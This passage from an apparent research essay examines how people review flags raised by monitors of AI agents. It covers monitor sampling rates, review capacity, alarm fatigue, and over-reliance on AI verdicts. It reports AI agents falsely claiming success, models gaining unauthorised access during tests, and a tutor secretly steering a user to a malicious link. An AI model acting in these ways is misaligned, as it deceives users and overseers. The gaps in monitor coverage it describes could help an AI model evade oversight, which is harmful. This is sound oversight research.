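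The team can use the stages to set an order of review instead of choosing one or the other. People can read the 4,083 actions that both stages flagged and then, if they have time, the 81,000 that only the first stage flagged. The second group contains about 10 more dangerous actions, or one in roughly 7,800, so at five minutes per action it would take some 650 hours to find each one. An organisation might spend that long to prevent a catastrophe but not to prevent the loss of an afternoon's work, and it would probably find a better checker for the second group before asking people to read it.

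When there are more flags than reviewers can read, choosing among them at random is the worst reasonable option. Reading them in order of suspicion or severity should be better if the scores are at all informative. Reading them in order of arrival is fine for a short burst, but if flags keep arriving faster than people can read them, the backlog grows without limit and reviewers spend their time on older and older cases. Raising the threshold removes the backlog, but reviewers no longer see the problems that score below the new threshold.

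The share of cases people read also limits how many problems they can see, even if the checker ranks every case perfectly. OpenAI escalates between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' trajectories. If one trajectory in 10,000 is a problem, a perfect checker could show people every problem at the higher rate, but only a tenth of them at the lower rate. Real problems may be rarer than that, in which case even the lower rate might be enough, but we can't tell from the escalation rate alone.

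### Who chooses the 50 transcripts

Pistillo and colleagues took Anthropic's weekly figures, 100,000 flagged transcripts and about 50 read by people, from two Anthropic publications, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same traffic. The first publication, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that AI companies publish a range of figures, including some on how well they oversee their agents. The second is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

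A ratio of one in 2,000 means that the monitors' flags are only a rough first selection. Software then filters and summarises them. It removes false positives and passes the remaining transcripts to researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). So people set up the process and make the final judgment, but software makes nearly all of the choices in between.

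Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 100,000 flags concern something serious. If the second stage selected transcripts no better than chance, the researchers would read a serious one about once every 20 weeks. If it were perfect, all 50 transcripts they read each week would be serious, and another 50 serious ones would go unread. The number of serious cases they see therefore depends heavily on the second stage, yet Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Pistillo and colleagues quote, that it hasn't extensively evaluated the summarising and human review steps.

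Some selection happens before the monitors run. One of Anthropic's two monitors reads all of the extended reasoning output from common agent software, ai.rud.is explains, but the other, which also takes the prompt into account, samples 25% of the high-impact actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. The cybersecurity incidents in the risk report all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. A single dangerous request there has a one in 500 chance of reaching the monitor, however good the monitor is. If an incident runs over 100 requests and the sampling is independent, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is about 18%.

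A small number of human reviews can still address many problems, because problems in different transcripts can share a cause. If a faulty instruction makes thousands of agents skip the same safety check, a researcher who reads one of those transcripts can fix the cause of all of them. Fifty well-chosen transcripts could then represent most of the week's problems. For this to work, the second stage has to group flags that share a cause and avoid filling all 50 places with the most common type. The approach also works poorly for problems that happen only once, such as an agent quietly copying itself to another machine.

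A surge of flags is harder to handle. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reviewers clearing 50 flags a week would need about two years to get through an incident that produced 5,000. In an emergency, the company would surely add reviewers or let them read faster, but it would have to do so while the agents were still working.

When a first scan flags too many cases for people to read, the second review has to be automated too. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. A person would need more than 75 working years to read those at one minute each, so Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about, or one for every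 2.3 million transcripts flagged by the first scan. This is some evidence that the search worked, although the team may have designed it with those incidents in mind.

In this search, one of Anthropic's models reviewed the behaviour of its other models. The models could share blind spots, and people who read the final output might not notice. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Those evaluators could check which transcripts the company chose, as well as its conclusions about them.

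### Comparing checkers at the same flag rate

If people can read only a certain share of cases, the useful way to compare checkers is to let each flag that share and count how many problems it finds. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares checkers this way on a common failure, in which AI agents report success on tasks they haven't done. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer a refund is on its way, but the database shows no refund.

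Advani's main data were 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which a program compares the final state of the database with what the task required. Advani found 616 clear cases of false success, then compared two ways of detecting them: a simple statistical classifier trained on which words and pairs of words appeared in each conversation, and language models that read the conversation and judged whether the agent had succeeded. If people review the 10% of conversations that a method ranks as most suspicious, they find 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best language model.

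That comparison is much less fair than it looks because the two test sets differ. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set but about 45% of the judge's. If 45% of cases are false successes, a judge that flags 10% of cases can find at most about 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct.

| Share flagged | Found by the classifier | Found by the judge | Most that a perfect judge could find |
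|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 6% | 11% |
| 10% | 72% | 13% | 22% |
| 20% | 89% | 25% | 45% |

AUROC allows a better comparison because it doesn't depend on how common the problems are. It is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen problem higher than a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier's AUROC was 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training, and no judge did better than 0.64. If the scores follow normal curves and 7% of conversations are false successes, flagging 10% of conversations would catch roughly 45% of the false successes with the classifier and 20% with a judge at 0.64. The classifier would then find about twice as many, instead of more than five times as many. The published 72% fits better with the classifier's AUROC of 0.94 on a random split, where the same tasks could appear in both training and testing.

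The judges failed because they tended to treat confident language as evidence that the task was complete, and agents that falsely reported success used such language. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The classifier, by contrast, had learned from labelled examples that certain confident phrases often went with failure. But the judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the best current models may be much harder to mislead.

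The classifier also did worse in settings it wasn't trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.69, depending on the type of classifier. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, it recovered to about 0.8. A company that wants a cheap classifier like this therefore needs people to label some cases first. It should also expect the classifier to get worse when agents change how they write. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdict in 20% to 25% of cases, for both the classifier and the judges.

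The classifier and the judge can be used together. Their scores were only moderately correlated, and a weighted average of the two raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. That gain is small given that the judge takes about 4 seconds per conversation and the classifier takes about a thousandth of a second. The judge might be worth running only on conversations the classifier has already flagged, much as Anthropic's slower second stage runs only on what the first stage flags.

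A flag rate of 10% would also produce far more cases than people at a large AI company could read. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, it would mean 5 to 10 million transcripts a week. Reviewers can read only the cases with the very highest scores, so a checker that does better at a 10% flag rate can do worse in practice if it gives a few harmless cases extreme scores. A company choosing between checkers should therefore compare them at the number of cases its reviewers will read, which requires a very large test set when the problem is rare.

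## How false alarms and frequent problems change reviewers' judgement

The third premise of the argument for targeting is that reviewers use the extra time on flagged cases well. A flagged queue could distort their judgement in two opposite ways. If most flags are wrong, reviewers may start dismissing them without looking. But problems are much more common in the queue than outside it, which may make reviewers too ready to see problems in harmless cases. Both effects can occur in the same queue. In the example of 10,000 cases, six flags in seven are wrong, yet problems are 14 times as common among the flagged cases as in the full set.

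### Ignoring alarms that are usually false

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to ignore alarms after many false ones. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% responded to either all the alarms or none.

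Matching works badly if people can't tell true alarms from false ones. With a precision of 25%, a person who responds to a random quarter of the alarms is right 62.5% of the time, while someone who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. The person who matches also misses three-quarters of the real problems. If a missed problem does far more harm than a wasted response, responding to every alarm would be better.

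Individuals can also respond very differently from the group average. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm for faulty products. The alarm's sensitivity stayed at 80% and its false-positive rate at 40%, but the researchers varied how common faults were, so its precision ranged from 10% to 90%. In the groups where precision was 50% or lower, average response rates looked much like matching. But of the 35 people in those groups, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all of them.

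### Alarms that people can check

The students in that experiment could not check whether an alarm was true, whereas reviewers usually can by opening the flagged transcript or scan, and this makes a large difference.

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 people check each alarm against reliable data. A check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on their other paid task. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, participants checked nearly all of them, and their final decisions on alarms were right 98% of the time. When 70% of alarms were true, participants accepted more of them without checking, and their final decisions were right only 82% of the time.

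This checking took time from the other task. In the groups whose alarms had a precision of 50% or lower, participants completed about 61 orders for chemicals, compared with 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment made each check take about 14 seconds, which changed little. But when a fourth experiment added another task, three of the 12 people with the least precise alarms went back to ignoring more than 90% of them.

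This is fairly good news for targeted review, because it suggests that people will put up with many false flags if they can check them quickly and aren't too busy. However, these participants worked for less than half an hour, and at least one alarm in ten was true. With the coding classifier from the previous section, only one flag in 49 would be correct if one action in 10,000 were dangerous. A check could also take ten minutes instead of eight seconds. We can't assume that reviewers would keep checking carefully for months under those conditions.

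*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) pooled 22 articles on how people use automated aids while doing another task. For every ten-percentage-point increase in precision, the share of alarms people accepted without checking rose by about seven points, and the share they checked fell by about five. Above a precision of roughly 70%, people accepted alarms unchecked more often than they checked them. Only three of the articles had data on checking alarms, so the 70% is a rough figure. Still, a more precise checker may lead reviewers to stop looking for the flags that are wrong.

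### Acting on flags and trusting silence

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act when the system raises an alert, and reliance is the tendency not to act while it is silent.

In theory, compliance should depend on the system's precision, and reliance on the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. In the 10,000-case example, these are 14% and 99.8%. A sensible person would therefore doubt each flag but trust the checker when it doesn't flag a case. False alarms wouldn't reduce that trust, because they don't make an unflagged case more likely to be harmful.

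Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In 40 of the 80 main trials, the gauge failed by leaving its safe range, and the students had to press a key. One group had no aid, another had an alarm that was always right, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of the 60% alarms caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other never gave a false alarm but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

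| Alarm | d′ on the gauge task | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.8 seconds |
| Always right | 3.20 | 0.4 seconds |
| False alarms, no misses | 2.04 | 1.9 seconds |
| Misses, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.9 seconds |

The students with false alarms did worse than those with no alarm. They responded slowly even to true alarms, apparently because they were double-checking the gauge, and still accepted about a third of the false ones. While the alarm was silent, they also did worse at the joystick task than students whose alarm was always right. Dixon and colleagues take this as evidence that false alarms damaged reliance as well as compliance, since these students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm went off.

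Other experiments had different results. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms made people trust the absence of an alarm less, although they hadn't designed their experiments to detect this. In a driving study, *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. Dixon and colleagues had only about eight people in each group, and they suggest that the frequent sounds may themselves have been distracting.

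The students whose alarm missed failures caught about 95% of those failures themselves, because the gauge was on the screen. In targeted review, nobody could catch the checker's misses this way, so the experiment doesn't show that a team should prefer a checker that misses problems to one that raises false flags. Its comparison between the two applies only to marking, where people still read everything. The useful result for targeted review is that many false alarms can make people slower and less accurate on the true ones.

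### The 70% rule

Researchers often say that an automated aid does more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70%. The figure comes from a 2007 analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which Rein, Masalonis and colleagues re-examined for the US aviation regulator in *Separation Management* (2012). Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid had significantly helped or harmed performance, then fitted a line through the scores. The line crossed from harm to benefit at a reliability of 70%, with a confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

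Rein and colleagues repeated the exercise with stricter rules for including studies, and measured the size of each effect instead of only whether it was significant. They found a similar crossover of 65%, but with a much wider interval, from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies showed any harm from the aid. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the journal version of the joystick experiment. Without those two studies, they would have found no crossover.

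Even if the figure were solid, it would be of little use for judging flags for rare problems, because "reliability" here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including the harmless ones it correctly leaves alone. By this measure, the checker in the 10,000-case example is 95% reliable, though only 14% of its flags are correct. A checker that never flagged anything would be 99% reliable. Rein and colleagues had this problem with software that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. It passed the threshold if they counted every pair of aircraft it had rightly ignored, and failed if they counted none.

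They found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped. In one of their studies, only 23% of the aid's alerts were correct, yet it helped students a great deal in a visual search task. The effort of checking a flag, and how well people do without flags, probably matter at least as much as precision. A team therefore shouldn't reject a checker because its precision is below 70%, or accept one because its overall accuracy is above 70%.

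### Overridden drug alerts

Hospitals and clinics have used flags long enough to show how people respond to thousands of them. When a doctor prescribes a drug, software can warn that the drug may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and almost 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders but fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

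Ancker and colleagues examined whether clinicians were overloaded or had got used to the alerts. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of visits a clinician handled made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although it should have if clinicians were getting used to them. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

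So the number and repetition of alerts seem to matter more than their age. But this was not an experiment, and clinicians who receive more reminders per visit may have sicker patients, for whom a routine reminder is less urgent. A repeated reminder is also less likely to contain anything new, so ignoring it may be a sound decision rather than a sign of fatigue.

Override rates vary widely. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts in 2020. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, reports that doctors overrode only 22% to 29% of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit. The studies covered different types of alerts, so the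 gap doesn't show that one group of doctors was more careful.

### Ignored or wrongly ignored

An override isn't necessarily a mistake, because the doctor may still follow the alert's advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for an override were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did what they said, about 60% of the overrides followed the alert's advice. But some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest, and only the patients' records could show how many.

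Data on a more selective type of alert also suggest that doctors can have good reasons for overriding alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had previously been prescribed such a painkiller, but the published counts imply that they overrode only about 4% of the rest. The doctors were clearly being selective, and they seem to have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again, although earlier tolerance doesn't prove that the drug was safe at the new dose or for longer use.

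Some alerts deserve to be overridden because they are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment whenever depression appeared on a patient's list of past problems, regardless of the reason for the current admission. Other alerts can be correct but still get dismissed because they appear at a bad time. A hospital doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a chart for a specific purpose and being asked to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority just then.

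Security teams also struggle to decide what counts as a false alarm. Analysts in a 2022 study by Alahmadi and colleagues attributed many of their false alarms to benign triggers, where the software had correctly detected an activity but the activity was legitimate. Monitors of AI agents will often raise the same kind of alarm. For example, a monitor may correctly report that an agent deleted a database when the user had asked it to. Giving the monitor the user's instructions might prevent this kind of false alarm, but making it better at recognising deletions wouldn't.

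To reduce bad alerts, Google withdraws automated code checks that its developers find unhelpful. This protects the developers' attention, but their reactions don't always show whether a warning was right. If Anthropic had withdrawn monitors whenever reviewers dismissed their flags, it might have removed the ones that correctly flagged its flawed training environments.

Leaving bad alerts in place can make overriding a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians may then overlook true alerts too. Override rates alone don't measure how often this happens, because a doctor who overrides 90% of alerts might be right every time or might miss every important alert.

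### When problems become common

Reviewers may dismiss too many flags, but a queue with many real problems also gives them reason to accept weaker evidence that an item is a problem.

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, examined this with 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital. Half came from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two radiologists had originally read each scan during normal screening, where cancers are rare. For the study, three other radiologists shared the work of reading the same scans, then read them again six weeks later with an AI system's scores and marks. Nobody told them how common cancer was in the set, but they could presumably work out that it was much more common than usual.

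The original radiologists had flagged 34% of the scans, meaning that at least one of the two readers saw something suspicious. The study radiologists flagged 59% without AI and 46% with it. From the counts of correct and false flags, we can calculate d′, which measures how well readers told cancers from healthy scans, and the criterion:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

As before, H is the share of problems flagged and F is the share of harmless cases flagged. A criterion of 0 lies halfway between the average impression from scans with a problem and the average impression from harmless scans. A higher criterion means readers require more evidence before flagging.

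| | Cancers flagged | Healthy scans flagged | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 64% | 4% | 2.04 | 0.67 |
| Study, without AI | 84% | 33% | 1.42 | −0.28 |
| Study, with AI | 78% | 15% | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

Without AI, the study radiologists found 77 more of the 379 cancers than the original readers, but they also flagged 109 more healthy women. Their criterion was almost one standard deviation lower. If only the criterion had changed, they would have flagged about 15% of the healthy scans while finding 84% of the cancers. They flagged 33%, so d′ was lower too.

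Two radiologists discussed every flagged case, but their discussion did little to correct this. In the original screening, discussion had removed 11 of the 17 false flags, but also the flags on nine cancers. In the study without AI, it removed only 2 of 126 false flags, along with the flags on 11 cancers.

### Did their judgement get worse?

The fall in d′ could have causes other than worse judgement. The study radiologists were different people, and they couldn't see earlier mammograms or the patient's biopsy history, both of which can show that something odd-looking is harmless. They also knew that a false flag wouldn't send a real woman for more tests.

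The scoring also gave the original readers an advantage. When they recalled a woman with cancer, the hospital could diagnose it, so the scan counted as a cancer. If they missed a slow-growing cancer and nobody found it within two years, the scan counted as healthy, and a study radiologist who spotted the cancer would have been marked wrong.

The formula for d′ may have created the apparent difference in readers' ability. It assumes that impressions from cancers vary as much as impressions from healthy scans, but some cancers are obvious and others were barely visible two years before diagnosis. If impressions from cancers were about twice as spread out, a change in criterion alone would explain both the original result and the study result without AI. The readers could then have been equally good at telling the scans apart.

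The study gives strong evidence that readers flagged more, but no evidence that their judgement improved. It doesn't show that judgement gets worse when problems are more frequent in the queue. It also didn't test the main benefit that targeted review promises, which is more time, since the average double reading took 13 seconds per scan with AI and 21 seconds without it.

The comparison between the two study sessions is fairer because the radiologists were the same. With AI, d′ rose from 1.42 to 1.80 and the readers became less willing to flag scans. The AI's threshold was set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it flagged far fewer scans than the readers did. Across the two reading positions, readers withdrew 168 flags, 111 on healthy scans and 57 on cancers, and added only six. If cancers do produce more varied impressions, most of this change could be another shift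 in criterion, in the opposite direction.

Problems will rarely make up half of a real flagged queue, so the effect should usually be smaller. In the MASAI trial, for example, radiologists called back only slightly more women for further tests with the software than without it.

Whether a lower criterion is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the reviewers of the 575 flags in the 10,000-case example behaved like the original radiologists, they would catch 51 of the 80 problems and wrongly reject 22 harmless cases. If they behaved like the study radiologists without AI, they would catch 67 problems but wrongly reject about 165 harmless cases, which is about nine more wrongful rejections for each additional problem caught. Those extra rejections could be well worth accepting if a rejection only makes an agent try a safer command, but they could do too much harm if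 each one means an unnecessary biopsy or a suspended account.

### Precision, override rate and wrong overrides

A team can detect both kinds of distortion only if it tracks three figures separately: the precision of the flags, the share of flags that reviewers override, and the share of those overrides that are wrong. The table shows three hypothetical teams reviewing the same 575 flags, of which 80 are real problems.

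| Reviewers | Flags overridden | Override rate | Real problems overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 495 | 86% | 0 |
| Choose at random | 495 | 86% | about 69 |
| Override almost everything | 529 | 92% | at least 34 |

The first two teams have identical override rates, although one catches all 80 flagged problems and the other catches about 11. The override rate is informative by itself only when it exceeds the share of false flags. The third team upheld 46 flags, so it must have dismissed at least 34 of the 80 problems.

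To find out how many overrides are wrong, someone has to review a random sample of them again, preferably without seeing the first verdict. A fairly small sample is enough to detect a high error rate. Among 100 overrides by the team that chose at random, a careful second reviewer would find about 14 real problems, compared with none for the team that was always right. Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate would require a much larger sample. The second reviewer should also check some of the flags that the team upheld, because a lowered criterion or unchecked acceptance would show up there. Combining the two samples gives an estimate of precision that doesn't depend on the first reviewers' verdicts.

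The figures should be separate for each type of flag and, where there is enough data, for each reviewer. An overall precision of 14% might come from one useful rule and another that is almost always wrong, and withdrawing the bad rule would save time while losing few correct flags. Averages across reviewers are just as misleading, as the chemical plant experiment showed, because half of a team might be checking every flag while the other half ignores them all.

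If reviewers override many flags and are rarely wrong to do so, the team has reason to improve the checker or remove repeated flags, since the reviewers are coping but wasting their time. If many overrides are wrong, fewer flags may still help, but the team should also find out whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge them. If reviewers uphold nearly every flag, the team should check whether the upheld flags were correct before concluding that the checker is excellent.

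## Whether to show a verdict, an explanation or the evidence

If a checker flagged the agent that tried to delete branches from a shared server, the reviewer might see the action alone or with up to four kinds of information. The evidence is source material, such as the user's request to clean up the branches. The reasoning is the checker's argument, perhaps that the user meant only the copies on their own computer. The verdict is the checker's conclusion that the agent lacked permission, and the confidence score is its estimate of the probability that the verdict is right.

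Everything shown with a flag could help the reviewer, but some of it is opinion that the reviewer can adopt without checking. Over-reliance means accepting the checker's judgement when it is wrong, and doing worse than without it. To detect this, researchers have to report reviewers' accuracy separately for cases the checker got right and cases it got wrong, because a gain where the checker was right can hide a loss where it was wrong.

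### Fact-checking with different kinds of help

Jain and colleagues did this with the 280 sentences on which their AI fact-checker was least confident. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly. One group of raters worked without the AI's help, and nine other groups each saw a different selection from its output. The groups averaged about 72 people, and everyone could search the web.

The evidence consisted of short quotations from web pages, which a program had checked word for word against the search results. Raters who saw the quotations also saw the AI's searches and their results. The reasoning split the sentence into separate claims, with an explanation of whether each was accurate.

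| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same plus reasoning, with or without confidence | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Higher | No clear change | No clear change |
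| Verdict and confidence | Higher | Lower | No clear change |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| All of these plus confidence | 84% | Lower | No clear change |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% can be calculated from the other published figures. One caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the appendices give 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown.

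Only the quotations clearly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no visible harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that the AI can find the right page but misread it. A rater who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly, while a rater who also sees the AI's interpretation may repeat the mistake. Selecting the quotations seems to matter too, because raters who got the search results without quotations spent the longest on each sentence and did no better than raters without help.

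Showing raters quotations, reasoning and verdicts together helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 69.8%, slightly higher than for raters without help, so the average alone would have hidden the harm.

Showing the confidence score didn't prevent over-reliance. The AI's confidence was 62% or less on all of these sentences, so raters who saw the score had good reason to doubt the verdict. When the AI was wrong, they still did worse than raters without help. A verdict without a score also seemed to lower accuracy in those cases, but that drop could be due to chance, so we can't tell whether adding the score made things worse.

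A score is useless if it doesn't distinguish the checker's right answers from its wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found that the AI's confidence did this no better than chance on 306 questions about deception. On one of the three test sets, its confidence was high even though about 40% of its answers were wrong.

Paying for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues offered some new groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. On the sentences the AI got wrong, raters without help did somewhat better with the bonus than without it (67% correct instead of 61%). But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences than raters without help.

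The result for quotations is less certain than the result for over-reliance. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of them made any difference, there would be about a one in five chance of finding at least one overall effect as strong as the one for quotations. The harm from combining reasoning and verdicts was far too large to explain by chance.

### Arguments for both sides

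Debate is a proposed method of overseeing AI in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides between them. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version in which neither side replied to the other. Raters saw two full outputs from the fact-checker, without confidence scores. One concluded that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

These raters were right 64.9% of the time, which isn't clearly different from the 67.3% for raters without help. They showed no over-reliance, but they gained nothing when the AI's usual verdict was right. They may have ignored the arguments, which contained twice as much text as the next longest kind of help. The researchers hadn't trained the model to argue for a given side. They cite earlier research in which debate helped only when the AI knew things that the judge didn't, whereas these raters could look everything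 up. So this is good evidence against giving reviewers two long arguments, but weak evidence about debates in which trained models answer each other.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) had more success with a related approach, evaluative AI, which helps people weigh the evidence for and against possible decisions instead of recommending one. In the study, people using it to report illegal content online made better decisions when the AI was wrong, but took longer when it was right. They also didn't reliably write better explanations of why the content was illegal. Because of the extra time, the study suggests using the approach selectively. A team could reserve it for types of flag that have often been wrong.

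### Raters with more practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at fact-checking. Without help, individual raters judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference to accuracy. Raters who saw the full message, including the verdicts and confidence score, were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than those without help.

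The AI's verdicts had not improved, and the more raters improve, the more accuracy they lose by moving towards the verdicts of a less accurate checker. Professional reviewers who judge the same kind of case every day are probably more like the practised raters than the beginners, so a message that helped in a short trial could do harm a year later.

Practice may also explain about half of the two-point gain behind the study's best result for the whole system. With routing by confidence and a majority vote among human raters, accuracy was 89.3% when the raters had no help and 91.3% when they saw quotations. But the researchers collected the ratings with quotations later, from a pool that included people who had taken part before. In the final round, with practised raters, the system reached 90.3% when they had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations. This comparison is rough because the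 final round had fewer ratings per sentence.

### Two suggested answers

In their follow-up on more varied questions, Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where the AI was least confident. In another version, the AI broke the question into smaller ones, people answered those it was unsure about, and the AI combined everything into a final answer. The table gives the accuracy of individual answers on the 122 questions in the results.

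| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| People with two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| People answering smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

The two suggestions raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points, but about two-thirds of that gain came from questions that the AI had answered correctly. The gain on the other questions could be due to chance. A person who copied the AI's answer every time would have scored 37.7%, nearly the same as people with suggestions and much better than people without. Copying would therefore look like a large improvement in human judgement, although the person would not correct any of the AI's mistakes.

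When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. Of those answers, 22% were correct, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right. People who rejected both suggestions were right 28.9% of the time. In the 76 cases where the AI was wrong, the suggestions didn't improve the majority answer of three people, which was right 19 times without them and 17 times with them.

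The suggestions worked best when people could check them easily. A question about a long story, for example, became easier when people knew which answer to look for in the text. When checking was tedious, as with deeply nested logical expressions, people tended to use the suggestion as a shortcut. On some types of question, they also often missed a correct answer that the AI had listed second, which suggests that they favoured the first suggestion.

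On the 17 questions about deceptive AI behaviour, the human majority was right on 9 without help and 13 with the AI's suggestions, while the AI alone was right on 14. In the cases where people benefited, the behaviour was deceptive, and the suggestion apparently made them look again at something they would have dismissed. This suggests that a checker's opinion can help by drawing attention to a case, although 17 questions are very few. In targeted review, the flag has already drawn the reviewer's attention, so repeating the verdict may add less.

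Breaking questions into smaller ones caused no clear over-reliance, but it failed on all 17 of these deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model that broke down the question produced ten smaller ones about gardening, such as how to remove weeds, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A checker that selects the reviewer's questions can therefore cause the reviewer to miss a problem, even if it gives no verdict.

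### Highlighted words for content moderators

The people in these experiments came from online panels. Professional reviewers know their rules and may respond differently.

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 800 posts without an explanation, 800 with a general description of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with highlighted words. The highlights marked, for example, which words referred to a group of people and which demeaned them.

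The general descriptions had no effect on speed. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. In a survey afterwards, 60% of the moderators said they had used the highlights consistently, compared with 8% for the descriptions. Moderators who already know the rules learn little from rereading one, but they still have to find the relevant words in the post.

Neither kind of explanation clearly changed accuracy, even for posts where the explanation was wrong or for harmless posts presented as violations, which each made up 10% of the total. The moderators therefore showed no sign of the over-reliance that Jain and colleagues found. This may be because they were experienced, or because they could easily check the highlights against the whole post, which took only seconds to read. Checking a claim about an agent's 50 earlier commands would take much longer.

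The speed gain might be smaller in practice. The researchers mostly used correct explanations from an existing dataset, because the best available model would have been wrong too often for the test. About 90% of the posts broke the rules, whereas in many review queues most flagged cases are harmless.

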